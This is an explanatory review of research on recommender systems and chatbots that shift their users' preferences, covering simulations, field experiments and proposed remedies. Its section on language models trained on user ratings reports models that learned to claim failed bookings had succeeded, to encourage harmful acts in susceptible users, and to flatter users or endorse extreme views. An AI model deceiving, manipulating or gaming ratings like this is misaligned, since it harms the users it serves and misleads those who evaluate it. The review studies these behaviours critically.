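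Basu and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a small simulated board that an agent moves around, and averaged the results over 20 runs of 1,000 rounds. The method reached a value of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus, while two methods designed to find stable policies made little progress. Their theorem guarantees much less. In the best case it covers, the method gets to within about R/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where R is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. No policy can be worth more than R/(1 − γ), so even a policy that earned no reward would meet the guarantee.

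In a 2026 follow-up, Mandal notes that both approaches to optimality need regularity conditions, and examines what a platform can achieve without them. By choosing at random among several policies, the platform can always reach *local* stability, where a rival policy is judged in the states that the deployed policies already visit. It can't always reach *global* stability, where the rival is judged in the states that it would itself visit. For a recommender, this means that the current feed may look fine in data on current users because those users have never been in the state of mind in which a different feed would do better.

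We therefore have algorithms that can find performatively optimal policies in small problems under fairly strict conditions, but no general method for a system the size of a video platform. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can benefit from changing its users long before it reaches an optimum.

### Learners that only care about the present

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published the first tests of whether a learning algorithm acts on an incentive to change its own data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. A myopic learner optimizes only its immediate reward, so in principle it should ignore any benefit from changing people, which comes later.

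In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. The learner can therefore accept an extra squared error of about 0.25 now to get an easier problem later, like the forecaster that announces 100% to make viewers predictable.

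The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation is the warning sign in this test because the researchers set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward.

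Simple learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues also tried adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, large populations often failed, even though the learners' own objective was unchanged. Some failed even when selection was based on a single round, because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a better score when selection happens.

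Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed without any selection, cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the learner mostly repeats its last action, its estimate for cooperating comes largely from rounds that followed cooperation (a reward of 0), and its estimate for defecting largely from rounds that followed defection (−0.5). Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting would earn more in any given round.

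This weakens the argument that a platform is safe because its recommender is myopic, since a company that keeps whichever recommender does best in a live trial is also selecting among learners.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top. The user then becomes more interested in that type, and more or less likely to return depending on how well the article suited them. Across 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed their interests both faster and more overall. The site usually ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

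The researchers built this simulation so that the system would change its users and drive some of them away, which made some shift certain whatever the algorithm did. They tested whether selection would add to that shift. It did so only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%; below that, population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training. They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site.

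### A recommender that polarizes users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that plans ahead, unlike the simple click predictor that Krueger and colleagues used. Their simulated platform makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right or strong right. A strong left user begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a post from each of the other two sources.

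Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the other side's posts makes partisans more partisan, an effect that some research on social media has found. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplies the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Right-wing users respond the same way to left-wing posts, and centrists don't change.

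Serving the strong left user only left-wing posts yields 12 clicks on average. Opening with one right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click but raises the expected clicks from the other 29 posts. A planner would therefore open with the right-wing post if it increased the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by more than about 2.6%. If the increase were 10% per post, seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would yield about 18 clicks.

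The trained recommender followed this pattern. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user each one was. It then showed mainly right-wing posts for about a quarter of the session, and left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user posts they already liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user not included in the training.

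So this system selectively changed its simulated users. A useful test, proposed by Kasirzadeh and Evans, is whether training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Here it probably would have, since it is hard to see why a recommender would otherwise show right-wing posts to someone it has already identified as left-wing.

The polarizing policy had little advantage in reward over a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. That rule also polarizes people a little, since about a third of its random posts come from each source. The recommender still learned the polarizing policy each time the researchers retrained it. They had deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the optimum, instead of the deep version used on large platforms, so their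 result is better evidence of what an ideal optimizer would do in this small setting than of what a real recommender would find.

### Simulated users whose tastes change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* goes further by measuring how much users lose by their own earlier standards. Carroll and colleagues represent each simulated user's taste as an angle, and users value an item more the closer it is to their taste. At each step, the recommender chooses one of six mixes of items to show, and the user picks an item, usually one that suits their current taste.

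Tastes then change according to a model adapted from economics. Users drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to see, but they also give some weight to their current taste. All users start with tastes near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random near two other tastes, at 80° and 270°, so a recommender gains engagement by moving users towards either one.

The researchers used the same learning algorithm to train a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, each with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of tastes. The last set is the tastes users would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

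| Recommender | Current taste (engagement) | Initial taste | Taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender made its simulated users easier to satisfy. Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the value of what users consumed, judged by their initial tastes, fell from 1.99 to slightly below zero. Anyone measuring only engagement would see a clear success and miss this loss.

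The myopic recommender did much the same to a lesser degree. Its users chose items worth 5.71 by their tastes at the time but only 1.99 by their initial tastes, so a good deal of the damage occurred without planning. As in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, a short horizon offers less protection here than one might hope.

The penalty adds the other two scores to the objective, with equal weight on all three. With it, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to their initial tastes, and the value of their choices, judged by those tastes, rose to 6.21. It also had the highest sum of the three scores, as expected, since it was optimizing that sum. But its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, and ended below that of the plain myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it would not be slight for a company that makes its money from engagement.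 Oddly, the penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement, perhaps because discouraging one shift led users towards another that increased engagement later.

A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. They used this model both to train new recommenders and to predict how those recommenders would affect users. They then tested long-horizon recommenders, trained entirely on the model, on the "real" simulated users. With the penalty, the recommender scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 when judged by users' initial tastes. Without the penalty, it scored 6.40 and −1.24.

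The model overestimated value in the worst case. For the unpenalized long-horizon recommender in the table, it predicted a value of 1.28 by initial taste, but the true value was −0.08. It still put the penalized recommender well ahead of the unpenalized one, which is what a platform would most need to know before a launch. Predictions for real people would probably be worse, because the historical data here came from a varied set of recommenders and the researchers knew the general form of the rule by which users chose items.

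Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the setting so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. They made some tastes more rewarding, let users' tastes move within ten steps, and started all users with roughly the same tastes. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find and use a profitable shift when one is within reach. The 31% figure does not measure how often real platforms offer such a shift.

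### Language models trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can adapt its words to each person, so it has more ways to raise its score than a system that chooses from a fixed list of clips. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly fine-tuned it to imitate its highest-rated conversations and avoid responses like those in its lowest-rated ones.

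The researchers tried four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | What earns a good rating | What the model learned to do | How it raised its ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a risky action, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers | Changed what users did |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, with susceptible users | Encourage those users and advise others sensibly | Picked out susceptible users |
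| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing that the booking worked | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip | Mostly gamed the ratings |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views | Gamed the ratings |

Only the advice setting clearly involves steering. The user arrives undecided, takes the risk after talking to the model, enjoys it, and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. Even there, the model changed what the user did within a two-turn conversation, and the experiment didn't test for a lasting change in what the user wanted. The researchers also specified that the harmful action would feel good, which they acknowledge isn't realistic for everyone.

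In the therapy setting, the researchers made as few as 2% of users susceptible. These users' background information suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings when it encouraged things like drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage such behavior in these users and to give the other 98% appropriate advice. The model also learned to do this when the background information didn't describe anyone as gullible, so it could pick up on other cues.

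Training favours a model that can tell the susceptible 2% of users from the other 98%, because it can win approval from both groups, while a model that treats everyone alike has to give up some approval from one group to gain it from the other. The harm is easy to miss in averages, because winning over every susceptible user would raise the overall approval rate by at most two percentage points. These models also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

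None of this requires users to change. The therapy model improved by learning rather than steering, since it got better ratings from people as they already were. A company could therefore ban every form of steering and still end up with this behaviour. The problem is that the rating is a poor measure of what is good for people. This supports the defenders' view that we should look first at the loss, although companies may be slow to give up a rating that is so cheap to collect.

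The booking setting shows how a model can move from gaming its ratings towards influencing people. It first learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, which users couldn't check. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the trained model began nudging users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users who give up on the trip no longer mind that the booking tool is broken. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

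Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, and the researchers expect better optimizers to make such tactics more effective. But their attempts to train over as many as ten turns were unstable and did not significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two turns. The experiments therefore support the concern that systems will exploit people's existing weaknesses for quick gains more than the concern that they will gradually change what people want.

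No real users took part, partly because involving them would have been hard to justify ethically. The closest human evidence Williams and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. That is again a way of gaming the ratings, and a rater who wrongly approves a piece of code still wants the same things from it.

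Later work covers more settings but still relies on simulated people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) turn from individual ratings to language models that compete for audiences. They consider simulated audiences a promising substitute for real ones, citing studies in which language models reproduced aspects of human behaviour well. A model can win such a contest by learning what its audience already responds to, so a higher score isn't in itself evidence that anyone's preferences have shifted.

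In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), the simulated users have no weaknesses to exploit. One is an encouraging learner, another cares about practical usefulness, and both accept refusals. A frozen language model plays these users, so training can't change them, while the model they talk to keeps updating on their feedback. Any misalignment that emerges must therefore come from changes in the model being trained. The experiment is a useful control for the others, because a chatbot may get worse after training on user feedback without changing its users or finding vulnerable ones.

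## How far real platforms can move their users

In simulations, researchers decide how easily users change. Real people may be harder to move, and a platform gains little by trying to steer people it can hardly affect. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner therefore proposed in *Performative Power* measuring how much a firm can change people through its choice of algorithm.

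### How power limits the gain from steering

Each user u has some data z(u) under the firm's current algorithm, and would have data z_f(u) if the firm switched to algorithm f. The firm's *performative power* is

P = the maximum, over all available f, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where dist measures how far apart two data points are. In words, it is the largest average change in users that the firm can cause by its choice of algorithm. An investigator has to decide which change to measure. For a video platform, z could be the hours viewers spend on radical videos or the kind of videos that creators make, and a platform might have a lot of power over one and little over the other.

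Suppose that a firm fits a model θ_SL to data from some earlier deployment, as in ordinary supervised learning, and let θ_PO be the performatively optimal model. Proposition 1 of *Performative Power* limits how much better the optimal model can be:

PR(θ_SL) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ 4LP

L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Any deployment leaves users within an average distance P of where they are now, so no two deployments can leave them more than 2P apart. When users move from the old population to the one that θ_SL produces, θ_SL's loss rises by at most 2LP. The optimal model's loss falls by at most 2LP when users move from the old population to the one it produces. Since θ_SL was at least as good as the optimal model on the old data, its loss after deployment exceeds the optimal model's by at most 4LP. Unlike the convergence guarantees for retraining, this bound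 holds even if people don't respond smoothly to the model.

A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit its users as they are. The paper compares such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

But the bound can be very loose. In the coin example, the keener viewers finish 75% of their clips under the stable forecast, and the largest change a different forecast could cause is a drop to 60%, so the power is 0.15. With squared error L is 1, which makes the bound 0.6. The stable model's whole loss is only 0.19, so this bound rules out nothing. The optimal model's actual advantage is 0.004. If the viewers were ten times less responsive, the bound would be about 0.06 and the actual advantage about 0.00002. Low power therefore shows that a firm can gain little from steering its users, but high power shows only that it might gain. High power doesn't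 show harm either, since a good hospital has a great deal of power over its patients' health.

### Monopoly, personalization and competition

In the earlier lending example, the bank's power over applicants depends on their alternatives. A loan was worth up to 20 points of effort to applicants, so the performatively optimal cutoff was 70 instead of 50. If applicants also had an alternative worth 15 points to them, they would spend at most 5 points on getting the bank's loan, and the optimal cutoff would fall to 55. A monopoly has the most power because its customers have no such alternative.

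Personalization adds to this power. A single cutoff changes the behaviour only of people a little below it, but a bank that could set a separate requirement for each applicant could make every applicant spend the full 20 points. A feed that adapts to each viewer is more like the bank with separate requirements.

Competition can eliminate a platform's power to move its users. If two banks offer identical loans, applicants go to whichever has the lower cutoff, so the banks keep undercutting each other until a lower cutoff would lose them money. A bank that then raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to the other, so neither can make applicants work harder to qualify. Few platforms are this interchangeable. For example, someone whose friends all use one social network can't get the same service from another.

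*Performative Power* also considers a market in which users are spread evenly over many firms with the same loss. As the number of firms grows, each has less power, and the market approaches a performatively stable point instead of the optimum that a monopoly would choose. Together the firms still shape their users, but no single firm can gain much by doing so deliberately. This isn't necessarily better for anyone, since a stable model can be the worst one available.

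On this account, whether a platform steers its users depends on its power as well as its objective, so two companies that both maximize clicks may have very different reasons to change their users. Carroll and colleagues likewise argue that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on how those people behave.

### Power over clicks

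To show that a real platform gains in the way critics fear, a study would have to find that users became easier to satisfy and that the system's objective caused the change, but most studies measure something simpler.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest one way to measure a firm's power without seeing its algorithm. If a platform could swap the top two items on everyone's page, its power over clicks is at least as large as the effect of that swap, because other changes it could make might have a larger effect. This assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. Hardt and his coauthors apply the method to an earlier study of search advertising, in which showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase on the second slot's average.

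In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. That case motivated an experiment by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), reported in *An engine not a camera*. 85 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their Google and Bing results at random. Over five months the researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

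Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it to about 16%. On pages with a shopping box, losing first place and appearing below ads and boxes together reduced the result's clicks by 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this figure in a thought experiment about a rival shopping site. If the site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is among the top two results, Google can influence about 30% of its search traffic.

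This large effect on clicks doesn't show that anyone became easier to satisfy. People clicked on different links, but they may have wanted the same things as before. The researchers assumed that rearranging one search has no effect on the next, so the experiment could not have detected a lasting change in taste. They also chose the arrangements themselves, so Google's objective did not cause the shift.

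In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks, so each ordering was close to performatively stable. If a search engine naively retrained on its own clicks, they could seem to confirm whatever ordering it started with. Relevance still mattered, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there.

### Experiments on feeds

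The largest of these experiments, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), involved about 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. Its algorithm selects posts to maximize the time people spend on the app, so here we know the objective. For 2 million of these users, the company replaced the algorithm's selections with randomly chosen posts. The study focuses on "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed mainly at India's Muslim minority.

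| Outcome over one month | Effect of random posts |
|---|---|
| Time spent on the app | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post after viewing it | +18% |
| Political attitudes (survey) | No detectable difference |

The first row shows how valuable personalization is to the company, but learning users' existing tastes could account for all of that value, since people spend less time on a feed that no longer matches those tastes. Without the algorithm, users became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see, and those with the most interest in such posts sought them out. If the algorithm had been sustaining that interest, we might expect it to have faded. The survey was precise enough to rule out changes in attitudes as small as five percentage points.

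This is good evidence against rapid changes in taste, but weaker evidence about slow ones. People had been using the personalized feed before the experiment began, so it tests whether their tastes fade within a month without the algorithm, but not whether the algorithm helped form them. Kalra also estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16%, but the model behind this figure assumes tastes are fixed. Some of the shift also came from changes in who used the app. The people who had seen the most toxic posts cut their viewing by 23%, and the most affected users moved to other apps.

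In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues (2026, cited in Chitiva and Hernández's *Platform-Induced Coordination*, 2026) did find that the feed algorithm promoted conservative content and made users' political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after the algorithm was turned off, so repeated small shifts could add up. But more conservative users aren't necessarily easier to satisfy. To show that they were, the researchers would have to find that the same feed got more engagement from people after their opinions had moved. The change in opinion might also have been a by-product of promoting what people already clicked on.

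Other experiments on attitudes have had mixed results. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Nyhan and colleagues, which found that like-minded sources on Facebook were common but not polarizing. It also cites a 2025 study by Piccardi and colleagues, in which reranking posts that expressed partisan animosity changed people's feelings towards the other side. Kalra notes that the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which failed to reduce polarization, relied on people who had agreed to take part. Some of these experiments replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, which still depends on whom users have chosen to follow.

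Feeds may also affect people in ways largely unrelated to their opinions. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026), an observational study of the social network Bluesky, concludes that themed feeds shape how people write as well as what they see. Users can choose these feeds, and someone who picks up a community's way of writing may not become easier to please.

Companies could test for the incentive directly. They could train one recommender to maximize engagement over several months and another to maximize immediate clicks, and give each to a random group of users. They could then show both groups the same feed and see which group engaged more. Outside researchers can rarely do this. They may be able to compare a personalized feed with a random or chronological one, but those feeds differ in much more than how far ahead the system plans. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that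 platforms routinely run large experiments but typically don't disclose them.

### Flattering chatbots

We know more about the objective in one case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

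OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

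The objective seems to have helped cause this by changing the assistant, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users had become easier to satisfy. People already tended to reward agreeable answers, and the model learned to give them, as the models trained on simulated users did. The A/B test could measure whether people liked the new model when they tried it, but not what they would want after months of flattery.

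A single conversation can nonetheless influence people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. This change in people's intentions toward someone else doesn't show whether they would give the chatbot better ratings next time.

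A company would have a strong reason to flatter its users if flattery made them want ever more of it, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version.

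Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead took an ordinary chatbot and made it more sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The two findings are compatible, since people may like some flattery without wanting more than they already get. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed affirming language from their neutral version. The tasks also differed, since Conlon and Schwardmann asked about decisions such as how to invest money. There, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the 249 experts they surveyed had not expected.

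### What people want after weeks of use

Neither of those results shows whether people's preferences change with use, but Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial that bears on this. Most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal problems with one of the three versions in 12 separate sessions. People felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions as the weeks went by, and the rise was steeper with the sycophantic one. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the rise can't have come from it getting to know its users. On this one measure, the same system pleased people more after they had used it for a while.

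The effect was small, and other ratings, such as people's mood after a session, stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers also fixed the chatbot's behaviour in advance, so no training objective caused the change.

After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others. If friends seem less satisfying, users have a worse alternative to the chatbot, which in the lending model gives a firm more power. But a difference of 0.19 points is weak evidence that this happens to any important degree.

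*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes another trial, a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, in which the conditions researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but that may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

The best evidence of a change in what people want comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it either warm and personal or cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference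 was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones.

Even so, the warm versions increased people's interest in seeking future AI companionship by about 6 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. People who used the warm versions were also sadder when conversations ended. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants became more attached to their chatbot while liking it less.

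Whether these people became easier to satisfy depends on what a company measures. Ratings would show that users of the warm versions had become harder to please and users of the cold versions easier. Return visits might show the opposite, if people acted on their stated interest in companionship. The trial can't settle this because the researchers decided how often people talked to the chatbot. They also decided how warm it was, and did not train it on the responses of the people it was changing. An incentive to change users would take effect through that kind of training.

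## Whether the incentive can be removed without giving up foresight

If training rewards a system for changing its users, the designer can try changing the reward. It is hard to do this without losing the benefits of foresight, such as the clinic's extra recoveries.

### Settling for a stable policy

A platform that only retrains on its current users never chooses a model for how it will change them. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the same approach for forecasters, who would keep updating their forecasts to match the latest probabilities. If this process settles, the final forecast is honest. They show that a prediction market also gives nearly honest forecasts if each trader has little weight in the market.

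This leaves a problem unsolved in their bank example, where three different forecasts of a run would each come true. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps updating moves to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually to 10%. One who starts at 70% moves to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually to 90%. Neither is trying to influence the bank, but the starting point largely determines whether it survives. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it safer for the outcome to depend on such accidents than on a goal. That is reassuring if the concern is a system that searches for ways to influence people, but it doesn't protect the bank's customers from a run.

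Retraining therefore still changes users, and a stable model may also entrench changes that earlier models caused. The platform loses all the benefit of anticipating how users will respond, and it can end up with the worst model available.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) points out that a model trained only on historical data might still choose predictions for their effect on outcomes if it has learned to search for high-scoring predictions and is then used where its predictions affect what happens. Selection among many models can have a similar effect, as it did in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, recommends against "black-box" retraining for high-impact uses such as credit scoring and bail decisions, even when people respond only weakly to the model.

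### Changing the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons make systems safer. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- The system can discover kinds of influence that take many steps.
- The gains from influence have more time to outweigh the reward lost along the way.
- Delayed costs of influence start to count against it.

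A system trained on three-step episodes can't practise a five-step plan, whether the plan is to change someone's tastes or to teach them something difficult. On the platform with two tastes, changing users was worthwhile only if the platform looked more than four steps ahead, so a three-step horizon would remove the incentive to change them.

Clickbait is a case where the longer horizon is safer. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a trusting user engages more with clickbait than with news, but becomes disillusioned after seeing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, a trusting user yields a reward of 3 for clickbait and 2 for news. A disillusioned user yields 0 for clickbait and 0.5 for news, and seeing news restores the user's trust. Over ten steps, starting with a trusting user, the results are as follows.

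| How the recommender plans | What it shows | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Clickbait and news in turn | 17.5 |
| Two steps ahead, with a new plan at every step | News every time | 20 |
| All ten steps as one session | News nine times, then clickbait | 21 |

The one-step recommender takes the extra point from clickbait and doesn't count the 1.5 points it loses on the next step. Counting one more step is enough to fix this. The recommender in the last row shows clickbait at the end of the session because its score doesn't include what happens afterward, so a long horizon with a fixed end can still leave users disillusioned.

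Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could let a recommender learn how to make people addicted, which takes longer to do and to produce reward. In the two invented examples, a horizon of two or three steps avoids both clickbait and the change of taste. A real platform can influence its users in many ways, and there may be no horizon that avoids them all. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy changes the person only if the horizon is an odd number of steps. Nobody expects to meet that case in practice, but it shows that we can't assume a simple relationship between horizon and influence.

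### Ignoring the route through preferences

Another approach is to let the system plan any distance ahead, but give it no credit for reward it gains by changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for *delicate* states. These are states, such as a person's political beliefs, for which a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

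A recommendation can affect a user's clicks by two paths. It can directly lead to a click by showing the user something they already like, or it can change the user's preferences, which then affect what they click on. An ordinary planner gets credit for clicks by both paths. A path-specific objective calculates the score as if the recommendation had no effect on preferences.

Let a be an action, ā a default action, and Z(a) the preferences that would follow from a. If U is total reward, an ordinary planner maximizes U(a, Z(a)), while a path-specific planner maximizes U(a, Z(ā)). On the two-taste platform, if users now have taste A, serving B eventually earns 0.9 per step because they come to like it. The path-specific objective scores each option as if users still had taste A. Serving B then scores 0.1 and serving A scores 0.6, so the platform has no reason to switch to B.

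Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on that path, beside a river. Under an ordinary planner, the robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific planner scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. The planner responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no incentive to cause them.

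Unlike the penalty on preference shifts that researchers tested in 2022, this approach does not penalize the system for changing people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, so a recommender could still plan to win loyal users by serving them well. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time.

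Users' interests still drifted. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones caused faster drift because they repeatedly showed each user the same topic. Moving recommenders between copies of the site, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate.

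Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is harmless, a property Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* (in a different sense from performative stability). They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. But in the 2023 experiment, X's feed algorithm made users more conservative, which is a reason to doubt this. Farquhar and colleagues also describe how stability could fail. If the content that most interests a user today also radicalizes them, a recommender will radicalize them without gaining anything from the change.

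The objective is also hard to calculate, because it depends on how much people would click on one feed if they had the preferences that a different feed would have given them. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this in general, because no real user has seen the first feed while keeping the preferences produced by the second. A platform would need to simulate its users or make strong assumptions about them.

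A system that ignores one way it changes users also ignores the harm it does that way. Suppose the designer of the clickbait recommender treats trust as delicate and holds it at its current level when scoring each choice. The recommender then ignores users' disillusionment and alternates between clickbait and news, just like the recommender that looks one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem when they judge each step by the preferences users would have had without the system. Those users would never have lost their trust, so clickbait looks better than news.

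The designer could avoid this by treating trust, like loyalty, as something the recommender may try to affect. But someone has to decide, for every part of a person's state of mind, whether the recommender may try to affect it. A path-specific objective that protected a student's taste for novels would give a literature teacher no credit for developing that taste.

### Changing the scoring rule

Forecasting offers a more direct test of whether a better reward can remove the incentive, because the only purpose of a scoring rule is to reward honest forecasts. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

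Without that assumption, an honest forecast generally doesn't score best, as the coin example showed. If the forecaster says 76% for the keener viewers instead of the honest 75%, the forecast error rises by only 0.00006, while the viewers' randomness falls by about sixteen times as much, so even this small exaggeration improves the score. Honesty is best only when moving the forecast wouldn't make the outcome more predictable.

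In Chan's model, the forecaster also faces audits, which reduce the exaggeration because the expected penalty grows as the forecast gets further from the true probability. If the expected penalty equals the squared distance from 75%, the best forecast for the keener viewers falls from 83.3% to 78.1%. With a penalty ten times as large, it falls to 75.5%. No finite penalty brings it to 75%, because the scoring rule still rewards the forecaster when viewers are predictable.

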